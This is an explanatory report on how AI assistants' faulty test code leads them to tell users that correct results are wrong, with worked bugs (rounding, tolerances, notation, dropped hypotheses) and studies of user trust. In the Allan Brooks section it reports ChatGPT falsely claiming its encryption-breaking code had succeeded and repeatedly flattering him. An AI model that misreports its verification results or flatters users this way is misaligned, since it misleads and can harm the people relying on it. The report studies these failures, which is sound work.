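# When an AI assistant's faulty test code tells a user that a correct result is wrong

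## What is a false refutation by a checker?

A false refutation happens when an AI assistant tells a user that a correct result is wrong. The result may be a formula, a theorem, an algorithm or a software fix. Assistants can now write and run code during a conversation, so they often test a user's result with a short program instead of just giving an opinion. If that program has a bug, a correct result can fail the test, and the assistant then tells the user it is wrong.

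In this report, the *claim* is the user's result, stated precisely enough to test. The *checker* is the program that the assistant writes to test the claim, and it ends in PASS or FAIL. The *verdict* is what the assistant tells the user based on that output. A checker that ends in FAIL usually also prints a *witness*, which is the specific case, with its values, where the claim seemed to fail.

### From claim to verdict

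Suppose a user claims that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². (They do: 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.) The assistant tests the first hundred values of n with three lines of Python:

```python
for n in range(1, 101):
    total = sum(2*k - 1 for k in range(1, n))
    assert total == n**2, f"FAIL at n={n}: {total} != {n**2}"
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the program adds up n − 1 odd numbers instead of n and immediately halts with "FAIL at n=1: 0 != 1". The assistant tells the user that the formula is false and gives n = 1 as a counterexample. Hardly anyone would believe this, since the first odd number is 1, not 0. The same mistake is much harder to see in forty lines of code about an object that nobody has computed before.

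The user stated a claim. The assistant turned it into a specification (the exact statement that the program is to test), wrote the code, ran it, read the output and gave a verdict. The bug above sits in the code, but a mistake at any of the other steps can have the same effect:

- A user who forgets to say that n is a positive integer invites a test at n = −3, where the sum is empty and n² is 9.
- An assistant that takes "the first n odd numbers" to mean "the odd numbers up to n" will compute 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 for n = 5 and compare it with 25. The arithmetic is flawless, and the program tests a statement that the user never made. This is a *specification error*.
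- The run itself can go wrong. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, a benchmark in which models write checkers for the work of other AI agents, note that a checker may catch its own internal error and return FAIL. That FAIL counts as a valid decision even though the program may never have finished its intended test.
- A run that times out has settled nothing, but an assistant looking for the word PASS and not finding it may read the silence as a failure.

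The last step, from "this run ended in FAIL" to "your formula is wrong", takes for granted that all the earlier ones were sound.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, applied much the same sequence to 100 popular Python packages. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, read the documentation, proposed a property that the code should have, wrote and ran a test for it, decided whether a failure was real, and filed a report. The researchers instructed it to test only properties that the code explicitly claims to have. Two of them reviewed 50 of the reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs.

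Some of the false alarms came from a wrong specification. The agent tested whether a class called `LookupDict`, which is technically a kind of Python dictionary, behaves like one. It doesn't, but a maintainer had already explained, in reply to a complaint from 2022, that it was never meant to. In another package, the agent found that a function named `easter()` sometimes returns a date that is not a Sunday. This finding passed the agent's own triage, and the researchers who had built the agent were convinced enough to report it themselves. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended because the function also covers the Julian calendar, though they conceded that this was confusing.

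### The four outcomes

A claim is correct or incorrect, and a checker returns PASS or FAIL, which gives four combinations.

| | Checker returns PASS | Checker returns FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is correct** | correct confirmation | false refutation |
| **Claim is incorrect** | false confirmation | correct refutation |

A bug that makes a checker reject a correct claim can also make it accept a false one. If the user had wrongly claimed that the first n odd numbers add up to (n − 1)², the same faulty loop would have agreed with the formula at all hundred values, and the assistant would have told the user that the false result was correct. A FAIL by itself shows only that the claim and the checker disagree, and either may be wrong.

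Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) built an experiment around this ambiguity in *Do LLMs generate test oracles*. They paired correct and faulty code with correct and faulty test assertions, in all four combinations, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each assertion was right. The model is old enough that its scores are of historical interest only, but the design is still useful because it treats the correctness of the test and the correctness of the code as separate variables. A false refutation corresponds to correct code with a wrong assertion, and the researchers point out that in practice this combination leads developers to investigate false alerts.

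The two errors need distinct names, but the usual vocabulary is inconsistent. Yin and colleagues use "false positive" for invalid work that passes. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses it for the opposite error, a passing test that someone reports as failed. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, uses the clearer terms "the miss" and "the false alarm". It also argues that no tool can simply tell you whether a program passed, and that the most a tool can do is help you decide.

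### Why a novel claim is the hard case

A *test oracle* is whatever a test uses to determine the right output. In the odd-number example, the oracle is the loop, which computes the sum that the program compares with n², the value from the user's formula. The bug was in the oracle, and nothing else in the program could have exposed it.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that correct, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is in any reference book, but a result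 that the user worked out last week is not.

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and sorted them by what justifies a pass or a fail. The justification can come from sources such as a written specification, an independent implementation, an earlier version of the same program, criteria that a person supplies, or the model's own knowledge. Most of these are missing when the claim is new, since there is no earlier version and usually no independent implementation. That leaves the user's own statement and whatever the model learned in training, which is very unlikely to include an unpublished result. The assistant could write a second program and check whether the two agree, but Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among implementations by one model lowest on their scale of independence, below a comparison between programs that already existed.

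When a user brings a proof of a new theorem, the assistant cannot always tell by reading it whether the theorem is correct. In research mathematics, a single wrong intermediate statement can leave every later step locally valid, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that the error can be invisible on the surface. Careful reading takes experts. The test set in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) contains 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, and it took two or three mathematicians per proof to establish that 13 were flawed. Models also have a record of accepting false statements, and BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), measures how often they claim to have proved them. An assistant that cannot be confident in its own reading of a proof therefore has good reason to turn to a program, and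 it then bases its verdict on the program's output.

The checker itself is often untested. In their paper on *Veritas*, a system that generates checkers automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that a coding agent normally finds its mistakes by running tests, but a checker has no tests to run because it is the test. In their setting, the work to be checked doesn't exist yet. In a conversation about a new result, the work exists, but the assistant can't use it to test the checker because the user and the assistant are still trying to find out whether the work is correct.

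### Three kinds of claim

How a checker can go wrong, and how much its FAIL is worth, depends on what sort of claim it tests.

Some claims are identities that a computer can check exactly, by expanding both sides or substituting the stated values and comparing the results. For example, *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, with three lines of computer algebra. The result of such a check doesn't depend on luck or on the choice of examples. If the claim is correct and the checker still returns FAIL, someone has made a mistake in the specification, the code, the run or the reading of the output, and the search for that mistake is finite.

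Other claims are universal statements, about every number or every input that a program might receive, and a checker can try only some of the cases. Software engineers call this property-based testing. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the statement under test as

$$\forall x \in X: \; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

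where *f* is the program, *X* is the set of possible inputs, *pre* is the condition that an input must meet to be valid, and *P* is the property that should then hold. A generator draws inputs from *X*, and an oracle decides for each whether *P* holds. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, draws 100 inputs unless told otherwise.

A universal statement can pass a hundred tests and still be disproved by one genuine counterexample. A checker will therefore report FAIL for a correct universal claim if it makes even one bad comparison in a hundred. The generator can also draw an input that violates *pre*, as in the test of the odd-number formula at n = −3, and the resulting "counterexample" has no bearing on the claim.

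Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They classified a random sample of 30 of the resulting test failures by hand and found that nine (30%) were real. The false alarms included tests that expected behaviour the documentation leaves open. The sample is small, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 48%, and the 30% is not comparable with the 56% above, which came from reports that a model had already ranked by quality.

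Whether a check is exact or sampled depends partly on the method the assistant chooses. The loop over a hundred values only samples the odd-number formula. An algebra system could instead expand (n + 1)² − n² to get 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. Together with the case n = 1, that proves the formula for every n, without a loop that could stop early.

The remaining claims are about empirical results and pieces of software, where "correct" means that the work satisfies a description. For example, a user says that a patch fixes a bug, or that a new routine runs twice as fast as the old one. The description never contains everything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must refund a customer. Company policy also requires the agent to ask for confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards, but the task text does not repeat these requirements. Whether a test passes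 can also depend on the surroundings. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes a test that gives a network printer one minute to print a page. If another computer has just sent the printer a long document, the test fails the printer even though it is behaving correctly.

Whoever writes the checker has to fill in what the task description leaves out, and can easily add a requirement that nobody asked for, called an *unjustified check*. In one of the tasks that Yin and colleagues studied, a bank's agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left off a look-up of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine valid solutions in the test set included that look-up, so the checker rejected them all. It reported an unsupported "mutation",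 although the look-up changes nothing in the bank's records.

People who write tests by hand make the same kind of mistake. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs with human-written tests, and flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject a valid solution.

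## What does a false refutation cost the user?

When an assistant tells a user that a correct result is wrong, the user has good reason not to publish or use it. If the user drops the result, no referee reads it, no colleague tries to use it, and nobody looks for the bug in the checker, so the error tends to go unnoticed. The opposite error is easier to discover. When an assistant wrongly tells a user that a result is correct, the user will probably do something with it, such as submitting it to a journal or building it into a product, where other people may find the fault.

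If this is right, people will undercount false refutations even if they are common. But the argument relies on two assumptions that may not hold: that users believe the verdict and give up, and that somebody competent would otherwise have looked at the work.

### Missed discoveries in science

Methodologists have argued about a similar asymmetry between false positives, where a statistical test indicates an effect that does not exist, and false negatives, where it misses one that does. When many published findings in psychology failed to replicate, reformers concentrated on false positives. Fiedler, Kutzner and Krueger (2012) objected in *The Long Way From α-Error Control to Validity Proper* that false negatives "often constitute a more serious problem" in behavioural science.

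Fiedler and colleagues draw on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, proposed only triples that did so, and announced the wrong rule. Fiedler and colleagues argue that testing a favoured hypothesis, however rigorously, cannot make up for failing to think of alternatives and test them. A correct claim that a user has abandoned is in much the same position as an alternative nobody thought of, because nobody is testing it and stricter standards for the remaining claims will not bring it back.

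Replication Index, a researcher's blog, discusses a 2026 finding that only about 50% of originally significant claims replicated. Many of the original findings may have been false, or most may have been true and the replications failed to detect them. The debate is hard to settle partly because a failed replication fits either explanation. Similarly, when an untested checker returns FAIL, the user's result may be wrong or the checker may be faulty.

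Journals provide some actual data, since they keep records of what they turn away. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced the later citations of manuscripts that authors had submitted to three leading medical journals. According to the Chengdu Institute of Biology's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), a Chinese summary of the study, the sample contained 1,008 manuscripts from 2003 and 2004. The editors' judgement was mostly good. Manuscripts that they rejected without review went on to collect fewer citations than those that they sent to reviewers before rejecting. But the journals also rejected the 14 manuscripts that became the most cited of all, 12 of them without review. (Leading journals reject most of what they receive, so one would expect many rejections on that list even if the editors had chosen at random.)

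*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that manuscripts that one journal had rejected and another had published received, on average, only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. By that measure, most rejections seem reasonable. But citations don't measure correctness, so neither study shows how often journals reject correct work.

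Siler and his co-authors could identify those 14 manuscripts only because they had been submitted elsewhere. A paper abandoned after its first rejection has no citations to count. Anyone trying to count false refutations by AI assistants would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because a rejected author can try another journal, while a user who believes a theorem is false has no reason to submit it anywhere.

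### Do people give up correct answers?

There seems to be no study of people who abandoned correct research of their own because an AI told them it was wrong. Such a verdict harms users if they believe it and act on it, and two experiments with lower stakes give some idea of how often they might do so.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 420 undergraduates a quiz of two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of the questions. The last was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answer. Of the students who had a conversation with the assistant, 42% gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a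 one-line hint without reasons. The researchers put the rate of switching by chance at about 3%.

Students were more likely to give up a correct answer if they knew the assistant had been right on earlier questions. Among students who were shown the correct answer after each conversation, 67% let the assistant talk them out of the correct answer on the fifth question if it had been right on all four earlier ones, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the corresponding figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. A user with a new result has no answer key for it, but may well trust the assistant because it has been right about other things.

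These percentages don't apply directly to research. The assistant had instructions to persuade and permission to make things up, and people lose nothing by changing a quiz answer. Someone who has spent months on a proof may defend it much harder. On the other hand, the assistant in the experiment couldn't point to a failed program run, which might have persuaded more people.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied a situation closer to a user's own work. Students in a Python course at the University of Illinois explained in plain English what pieces of code do, and an automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong. The grader was about 87% accurate. To get more errors to study, the researchers set it to pass every answer on two questions and fail every answer on two others. The students then answered a slightly changed version of each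 question.

In an online survey, students had an estimated 67.0% chance of getting the changed question right if their correct answer had passed and a 36.3% chance if it had failed, based on the researchers' statistical model. However, the survey included only 19 cases in which a correct answer failed. In interviews, where students had to talk through their thinking, the chances were 67.1% and 61.7%, and the difference was not significant. Li and colleagues suspect that explaining themselves protected the interviewees by making them think harder.

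The same study is also evidence that false refutations are easier to notice than false confirmations. Students spent more time on the feedback when the grader wrongly failed them, and often skimmed or skipped it when they passed. In the interviews, they realised that the answer was correct in 78% of false refutations, but that it was wrong in only 32% of false confirmations. False confirmations also reduced later success in both settings, for example from 37.2% to 16.3% in the survey.

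The user probably has more trouble spotting a false confirmation than a false refutation. The reverse is true for everyone else, because other people may still examine the work after a false confirmation, whereas after a false refutation the user may be the only person in a position to object.

### What the user stands to lose

Most obviously, the user can lose the work itself. If they abandon a correct result, other people have to do without it until somebody finds it again, and that person will get the credit. Even a temporary false refutation can make a user lose priority, because another group may publish during the month it takes to find the bug.

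Users who don't give up will probably try to repair the result, and they may replace a true result with a false one. For example, a user who trusted the faulty odd-number loop could "correct" n² to (n − 1)², which passes the loop's test. Similarly, after the grader marked a correct answer wrong, one of the students in Illinois decided that the words "from list x" were unnecessary. The course required that kind of detail, and the student got the next version of the question wrong for leaving it out.

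A user might also weaken a correct theorem to fit the faulty test. Suppose a checker stores the sum of the first n odd numbers as a 32-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. The first failure would come at n = 46,341, and the user might respond by claiming the formula only for smaller n. Nobody would do this to such a familiar formula, but with an unfamiliar one it is a natural response to an apparent counterexample. This loss is especially hard to detect because the weaker theorem is true, so peer reviewers can find no mistake in it and never consider the stronger one.

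Finally, a user who discovers the bug may stop believing refutations that are correct. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students saw the right answer after every conversation. An assistant that was right half the time persuaded 77% of the students it disagreed with on the first question, but only 54% on the fourth. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the assistant was unreliable, but people can lose too much. The students in Illinois guessed on average that their grader failed about a third of all correct answers, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which students overestimated this rate for a similar grader. They also cite a study in which students often appealed against a failing mark when their answer was wrong.

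### Who is most exposed?

A colleague who knows the subject can prevent much of this. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes a program that sometimes took points off for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page. When students complained, the teacher checked their work and restored the points. A mathematician in a university department can similarly ask a colleague to check a result. An amateur or a programmer working alone often can't, and may be using an assistant for that reason.

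Asking another person helps less if that person also defers to the AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed teachers identical student work with a score labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label. The label made no significant difference when scores were too lenient. These teachers said they distrusted AI, according to the headline of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If colleagues behave in the same way, asking one only partly protects the user from a false refutation.

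### When the claim really is wrong

Most people who announce a major discovery in a field they have never studied are wrong. Few specialists would dispute this, though nobody seems to have measured the proportion. An assistant that aimed only to avoid false refutations would encourage many of these people, which can do serious harm.

The best-documented example is the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area who had not finished high school. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about pi, then spent 300 hours over 21 days developing what he took to be a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him (Hill and Freedman, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, New York Times, August 2025; republished by DT Next).

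Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break standard encryption with the theory. When these made little progress, it reported success, and Brooks didn't have the expertise to tell that this was false. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the reporters and was not persuaded. He told them that a language model asked to verify something with code will often "just cheat".

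Brooks skipped meals, neglected his job and tried to warn the National Security Agency that the world's encryption was no longer safe. He called the moment he realised none of it was real "totally devastating". OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident because it harmed a person's health. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that Brooks is suing OpenAI and that he claims ChatGPT destroyed his reputation. Michigan Public (2026) describes a support group for people with similar experiences.

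This case also weakens the assumption that other people will catch a false confirmation. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies, and only one person, a mathematician at a US federal agency, replied to ask for proof. ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. Experts tend to ignore unsolicited discoveries whether or not they are correct, so an outsider's false result can go uncorrected long after a false confirmation. In the end he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. Gemini was right, but it was judging a description of the work, and an unknown author with a correct but very surprising theorem might easily get the same answer.

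Making an assistant more reluctant to say "wrong" would therefore reduce false refutations but lead it to accept more wrong results. Journals face a similar problem. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2016), summarizing a study by Siler and his co-authors, notes that methods that raise the average quality of published science may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. An assistant that tests its checker before relying on it can reduce both kinds of error, since a single bug can cause either.

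## Which bugs make a checker reject a correct result?

A good way to study these bugs is to use a result that sounds unlikely but that anyone can confirm by hand, because a program that rejects it must be wrong. One example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5 and announced on 19 July 2026.

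### The conjecture and the counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point, such as (x, y, z), into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around a given point. It is calculated from the partial derivatives, the rates at which each output changes with each input. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere never folds or crushes space around any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then send every point back to where it started.

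Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in this general form in 1939. The famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

Alpöge's map has three outputs. With u short for 1 + xy and v short for 4 + 3xy, they are:

$$f_1 = u^3 z + y^2 uv$$
$$f_2 = y + 3xu^2 z + 3xy^2 v$$
$$f_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Alpöge also gave three points. The first is (0, 0, −1/4), the second is (1, −3/2, 13/2), and the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). He claimed that the map sends all of them to (−1/4, 0, 0) and that its determinant is −2 everywhere. If so, the conjecture is false, because a map that sends three different points to the same place has no inverse.

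The three points take a few minutes with a pencil. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and every term with a factor of x or y disappears, so only z = −1/4 remains, in the first output. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so u and v are both −1/2. The outputs are then:

- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

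The third point has the opposite signs for x and y. This leaves xy and y² unchanged, so f₁ is still −1/4. Every term of f₂ and f₃ changes sign, so both sums are still 0.

The determinant takes longer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post about the discovery, calls it a "tedious but simple calculus exercise". Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives a shorter route. Let γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, so that the third output is just γx. Gao builds the map as a chain of five simpler maps, and the determinant of a chain is the product of the determinants of its links. Here these are x³, 1, γ, 2γ² and 1/(γx)³, and their product is 2. The chain lists the three outputs in reverse order, and swapping the first and the last changes the sign, which gives −2. (The last link divides by γx, so the argument skips the points where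 γx is 0. But a polynomial that equals −2 everywhere else must equal −2 there too.)

A correct checker for the determinant is short:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
F = Matrix([(1 + x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1 + x*y)*(4 + 3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*(1 + x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))   # prints -2
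```

This check uses SymPy, Python's algebra library, and is exact, so it determines the determinant's value for all points. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

### Fourteen models and one map

Soon after the announcement, the data scientist Max Woolf gave the map to 14 language models from different companies. He wrote as a user who thought he had found a counterexample, and he included the determinant and the three points. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed the claim. Five (GLM 5.2, Laguna XS 2.1, Mercury 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and North Mini Code) rejected it, arguing that the determinant is not constant. The other two gave no verdict. MiniMax M3 ran over its length limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the counterexample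 was already known and asked for more information.

This was an informal test, and the same models might have answered differently on a second attempt. They had no web search. Woolf doesn't mention any tool for running code, so the models probably worked out their refutations in written algebra rather than by running a faulty program.

Woolf wrote that he didn't know enough mathematics to find the flaw in the five arguments. In a follow-up, he told the models that his cat had typed the formula by jumping on the keyboard. Nemotron accepted that the map sends different points to the same place, but again denied that the determinant is constant. It also called the map "cubic", although Gao gives the degrees of the three outputs as 7, 6 and 4. The wrong degree suggests that the model handled the formula carelessly, though it doesn't explain the wrong determinant. GLM 5.2 eventually accepted the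 result in the cat version, so its earlier rejection may well have been a slip rather than an inability to do the algebra.

The algebra is easy to get wrong. The last term of f₂, 3xy²(4 + 3xy), contains x twice. Someone who differentiates it with respect to x but overlooks the x inside the brackets gets 3y²(4 + 3xy), which is missing 9xy³. The missing term is zero when x = 0, so the determinant still comes out as −2 there, but at (1, 1, 0) it comes out as −155. Someone who sees both values would naturally conclude that the determinant varies and that the user is wrong.

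The true determinant is constant only because many terms cancel exactly, so almost any mistake leaves terms that depend on x, y or z. This may be why all five models gave the same reason. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because different mistakes in this calculation usually lead to the same wrong verdict.

The models may also have expected the claim to be false. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that when Claude was asked what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, it replied that nobody had found one, which was true when the model was trained. An assistant that starts from this position has little reason to recheck a calculation that agrees with it.

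### Rounding

SymPy would not have lost the term 9xy³, but an assistant that runs code can still get the determinant wrong. Suppose it decides to test the claim numerically, and picks (10, 10, 10) as one of its points. The nine derivatives there are whole numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3{,}667{,}300 & 4{,}281{,}380 & 1{,}030{,}301 \\ 1{,}093{,}230 & 878{,}401 & 306{,}030 \\ -3{,}598 & -300 & -1{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

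Working out the determinant along the top row gives one positive term and two negative ones. Together they come to

$$2{,}918{,}345{,}919{,}797{,}198 - 2{,}918{,}345{,}919{,}797{,}200 = -2.$$

The answer is the difference between two nearly equal numbers in the quadrillions. Python normally stores non-whole numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. At this size, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 0.5 apart, which is only just precise enough for the calculation above because every number in it is whole. However, an error of one part in a billion in the top-left derivative (3,667,300.004 instead of 3,667,300) changes the answer by about 2.9 million.

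Many numerical programs make larger errors than that because they estimate derivatives. They change one input by a small step, compute the change in the output, and divide by the step. With a step of one millionth, this method gives a determinant of about −1.56 million at (10, 10, 10), even without rounding. Rounding can add an error of similar size. The assistant then has what looks like a precise counterexample to the user's correct claim that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

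Even with accurate derivatives, the check can still fail when the inputs are large. At (100, 100, 100), the two numbers that should differ by 2 are each about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Double-precision numbers of that size are about 35 trillion apart, so the computed difference is either zero or at least 35 trillion in size, never −2. Some libraries have this problem with much smaller numbers. PyTorch, which programmers use to train neural networks and which can also compute derivatives, stores numbers in half as many bits by default, so around three quadrillion its numbers are 268 million apart.

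The same faulty program would probably pass the map at points close to the origin. At (1, 1, 0), the three terms are −208, −738 and 944, which are small enough to add without losing much precision. So whether the assistant tells the user that the result is right or wrong can depend on which points it happened to sample.

Exact arithmetic avoids the problem. Python's whole numbers can be as long as memory allows, and a program that uses only them gets −2 at both (10, 10, 10) and (100, 100, 100). Gao verified every identity in the paper in exact rational arithmetic, which keeps a number like 13/2 as a fraction.

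### Tolerances

Rounded numbers rarely match exactly. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false because the left side comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Programmers therefore usually accept two numbers as equal if the difference is small. Python's standard function for this, `math.isclose`, allows a difference of one part in a billion by default.

If the user claims that two things are equal, a loose tolerance makes the checker more likely to accept a false claim. For example, an assistant could pass the two sixteen-digit numbers from (10, 10, 10) to `math.isclose`. The function would return `True`, but it would also return `True` if the determinant there were a million.

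If the user claims that two things are never equal, a generous tolerance has the opposite effect, and the checker rejects correct work. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is a claim of this sort. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A checker could search for a counterexample by trying many combinations and calling `math.isclose` on the two sides. Sooner or later it would try

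$$1782^{12} + 1841^{12} \quad \text{and} \quad 1922^{12}.$$

Both are 40-digit numbers. The sum on the left begins 2,541,210,258 and the number on the right begins 2,541,210,259. They differ by about 2.8 parts in ten billion, which is within the default tolerance, so the program announces a counterexample to one of the most famous theorems in mathematics. (The near miss is an old joke. It appeared in the background of a 1995 episode of *The Simpsons*, for viewers whose pocket calculators would show the two sides as equal.)

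You can see without a computer that this equation is wrong. Any power of an even number is even, and any power of an odd number is odd, so the left side is an even number plus an odd number, which is odd, while the right side is even. The two sides differ by about 7 × 10²⁹. In this case, dropping the tolerance and comparing the whole numbers with `==` fixes the bug.

So a programmer can't prevent false refutations just by loosening the tolerance, because a strict comparison of rounded numbers causes the one for the determinant, but a loose comparison causes the one for Fermat's theorem.

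### Notation, ranges and crashes

A checker can reject a correct result because the formula was mistranslated into code. Alpöge's formula contains "xy", meaning x times y. If an assistant pastes it into SymPy as text, SymPy by default reads `xy` as a single new variable unrelated to x or y. It then computes the derivative of (1 + xy)³ with respect to x as zero. When x = 0, the determinant comes out as −2(1 + xy)³, which looks like an ordinary algebraic answer but isn't the constant −2 it should be.

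The symbol for powers causes similar trouble. Most people type n² as n^2, but in Python ^ stands for an operation on binary digits called XOR, so 5^2 is 7, not 25. A test of the odd-number formula would fail at n = 1, where Python evaluates 1^2 as 3. Python stops with an error message when ^ is used with fractions, such as the −3/2 in Alpöge's points, but with whole numbers the program continues and gives wrong answers.

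A loop can also run too far. Leonhard Euler noticed that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. An assistant that tests this with `range(41)` also checks n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Unlike the faulty odd-number loop, this one prints a number that really isn't prime, so rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the bug. The user has to notice that the claim doesn't cover n = 40.

A test can also crash before it compares anything. Gao also writes Alpöge's map in a form that shows where it comes from. The third output is still γx, but the first is a fraction with denominator (γx)² and the second a fraction with denominator γx. Both divisions are exact, so the map is the same. But a program that copies this form literally divides by γx, which is 0 at all three of the points that Alpöge's claim depends on. Ordinary Python stops with a division error. If the assistant has wrapped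 the test in a handler that turns any error into FAIL, the user is wrongly told that the points don't match.

NumPy, a library for numerical work, makes this harder to notice. With its own number types, it prints a warning, returns "nan" (not a number) and continues. Since nan doesn't equal any number, comparing it with −1/4 gives false, and the checker reports an ordinary mismatch.

A timeout can lead to the same verdict. Suppose the assistant ignores the three points Alpöge supplied and has the computer try random pairs of inputs, looking for two with the same output. Such a search will almost never find a pair, even though the map is not one-to-one. If the program runs out of time without finding one, the assistant might report that the map seems to be reversible. But Alpöge claimed only that such points exist, and a failed search can't refute that.

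### Testing a statement the user never made

In most of the examples so far, the assistant knew what to test, but the program tested something else by accident. These are *coding errors*, and one can find them by comparing the program with the statement it is supposed to test. To find a specification error, one has to compare the statement itself with what the user claimed.

The same line of code can come from a coding error or a wrong specification. If an assistant correctly takes Euler's claim to end at 39 but types 41 instead of 40 in the loop, it has made a coding error. If it takes the claim to end at 40, the loop correctly implements a wrong specification. The tolerance in the Fermat checker is also a borderline case. A program that uses `math.isclose` in effect tests whether the two sides ever come within one part in a billion of each other. They do, so the program is correct about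 that statement, but Fermat's claim is about exact equality.

**Dropped hypotheses.** Leaving out one of a theorem's conditions can turn a true statement into a false one. Gao recounts that Wang proved the Jacobian conjecture for maps of degree at most 2, in any number of dimensions. Suppose a user brings an assistant a new proof of Wang's theorem, and the assistant writes down "polynomial maps with a constant non-zero determinant have a polynomial inverse" but forgets the limit on the degree. It can then produce Alpöge's map, confirm the determinant and the three points in exact arithmetic, and declare the theorem false. The calculations are correct, but Wang's theorem doesn't cover the map because it has degree 7.

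The number of dimensions matters in the same way. Alpöge's map needs three dimensions, so it is irrelevant to claims about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

The word "constant" is also easy to leave out. In one dimension the conjecture is true and almost trivial, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. A checker that requires only that the slope never be zero will accept x + x³ as a test case, since its slope, 1 + 3x², is at least 1 for every real x. This function has an inverse, but the inverse involves cube roots, so it isn't a polynomial. In two dimensions, a checker with the same bug would accept a map that Sergey Pinchuk constructed long before 2026. According to Gao, the map's determinant is never zero on the real plane but isn't constant, and the map sends different points to the same place.

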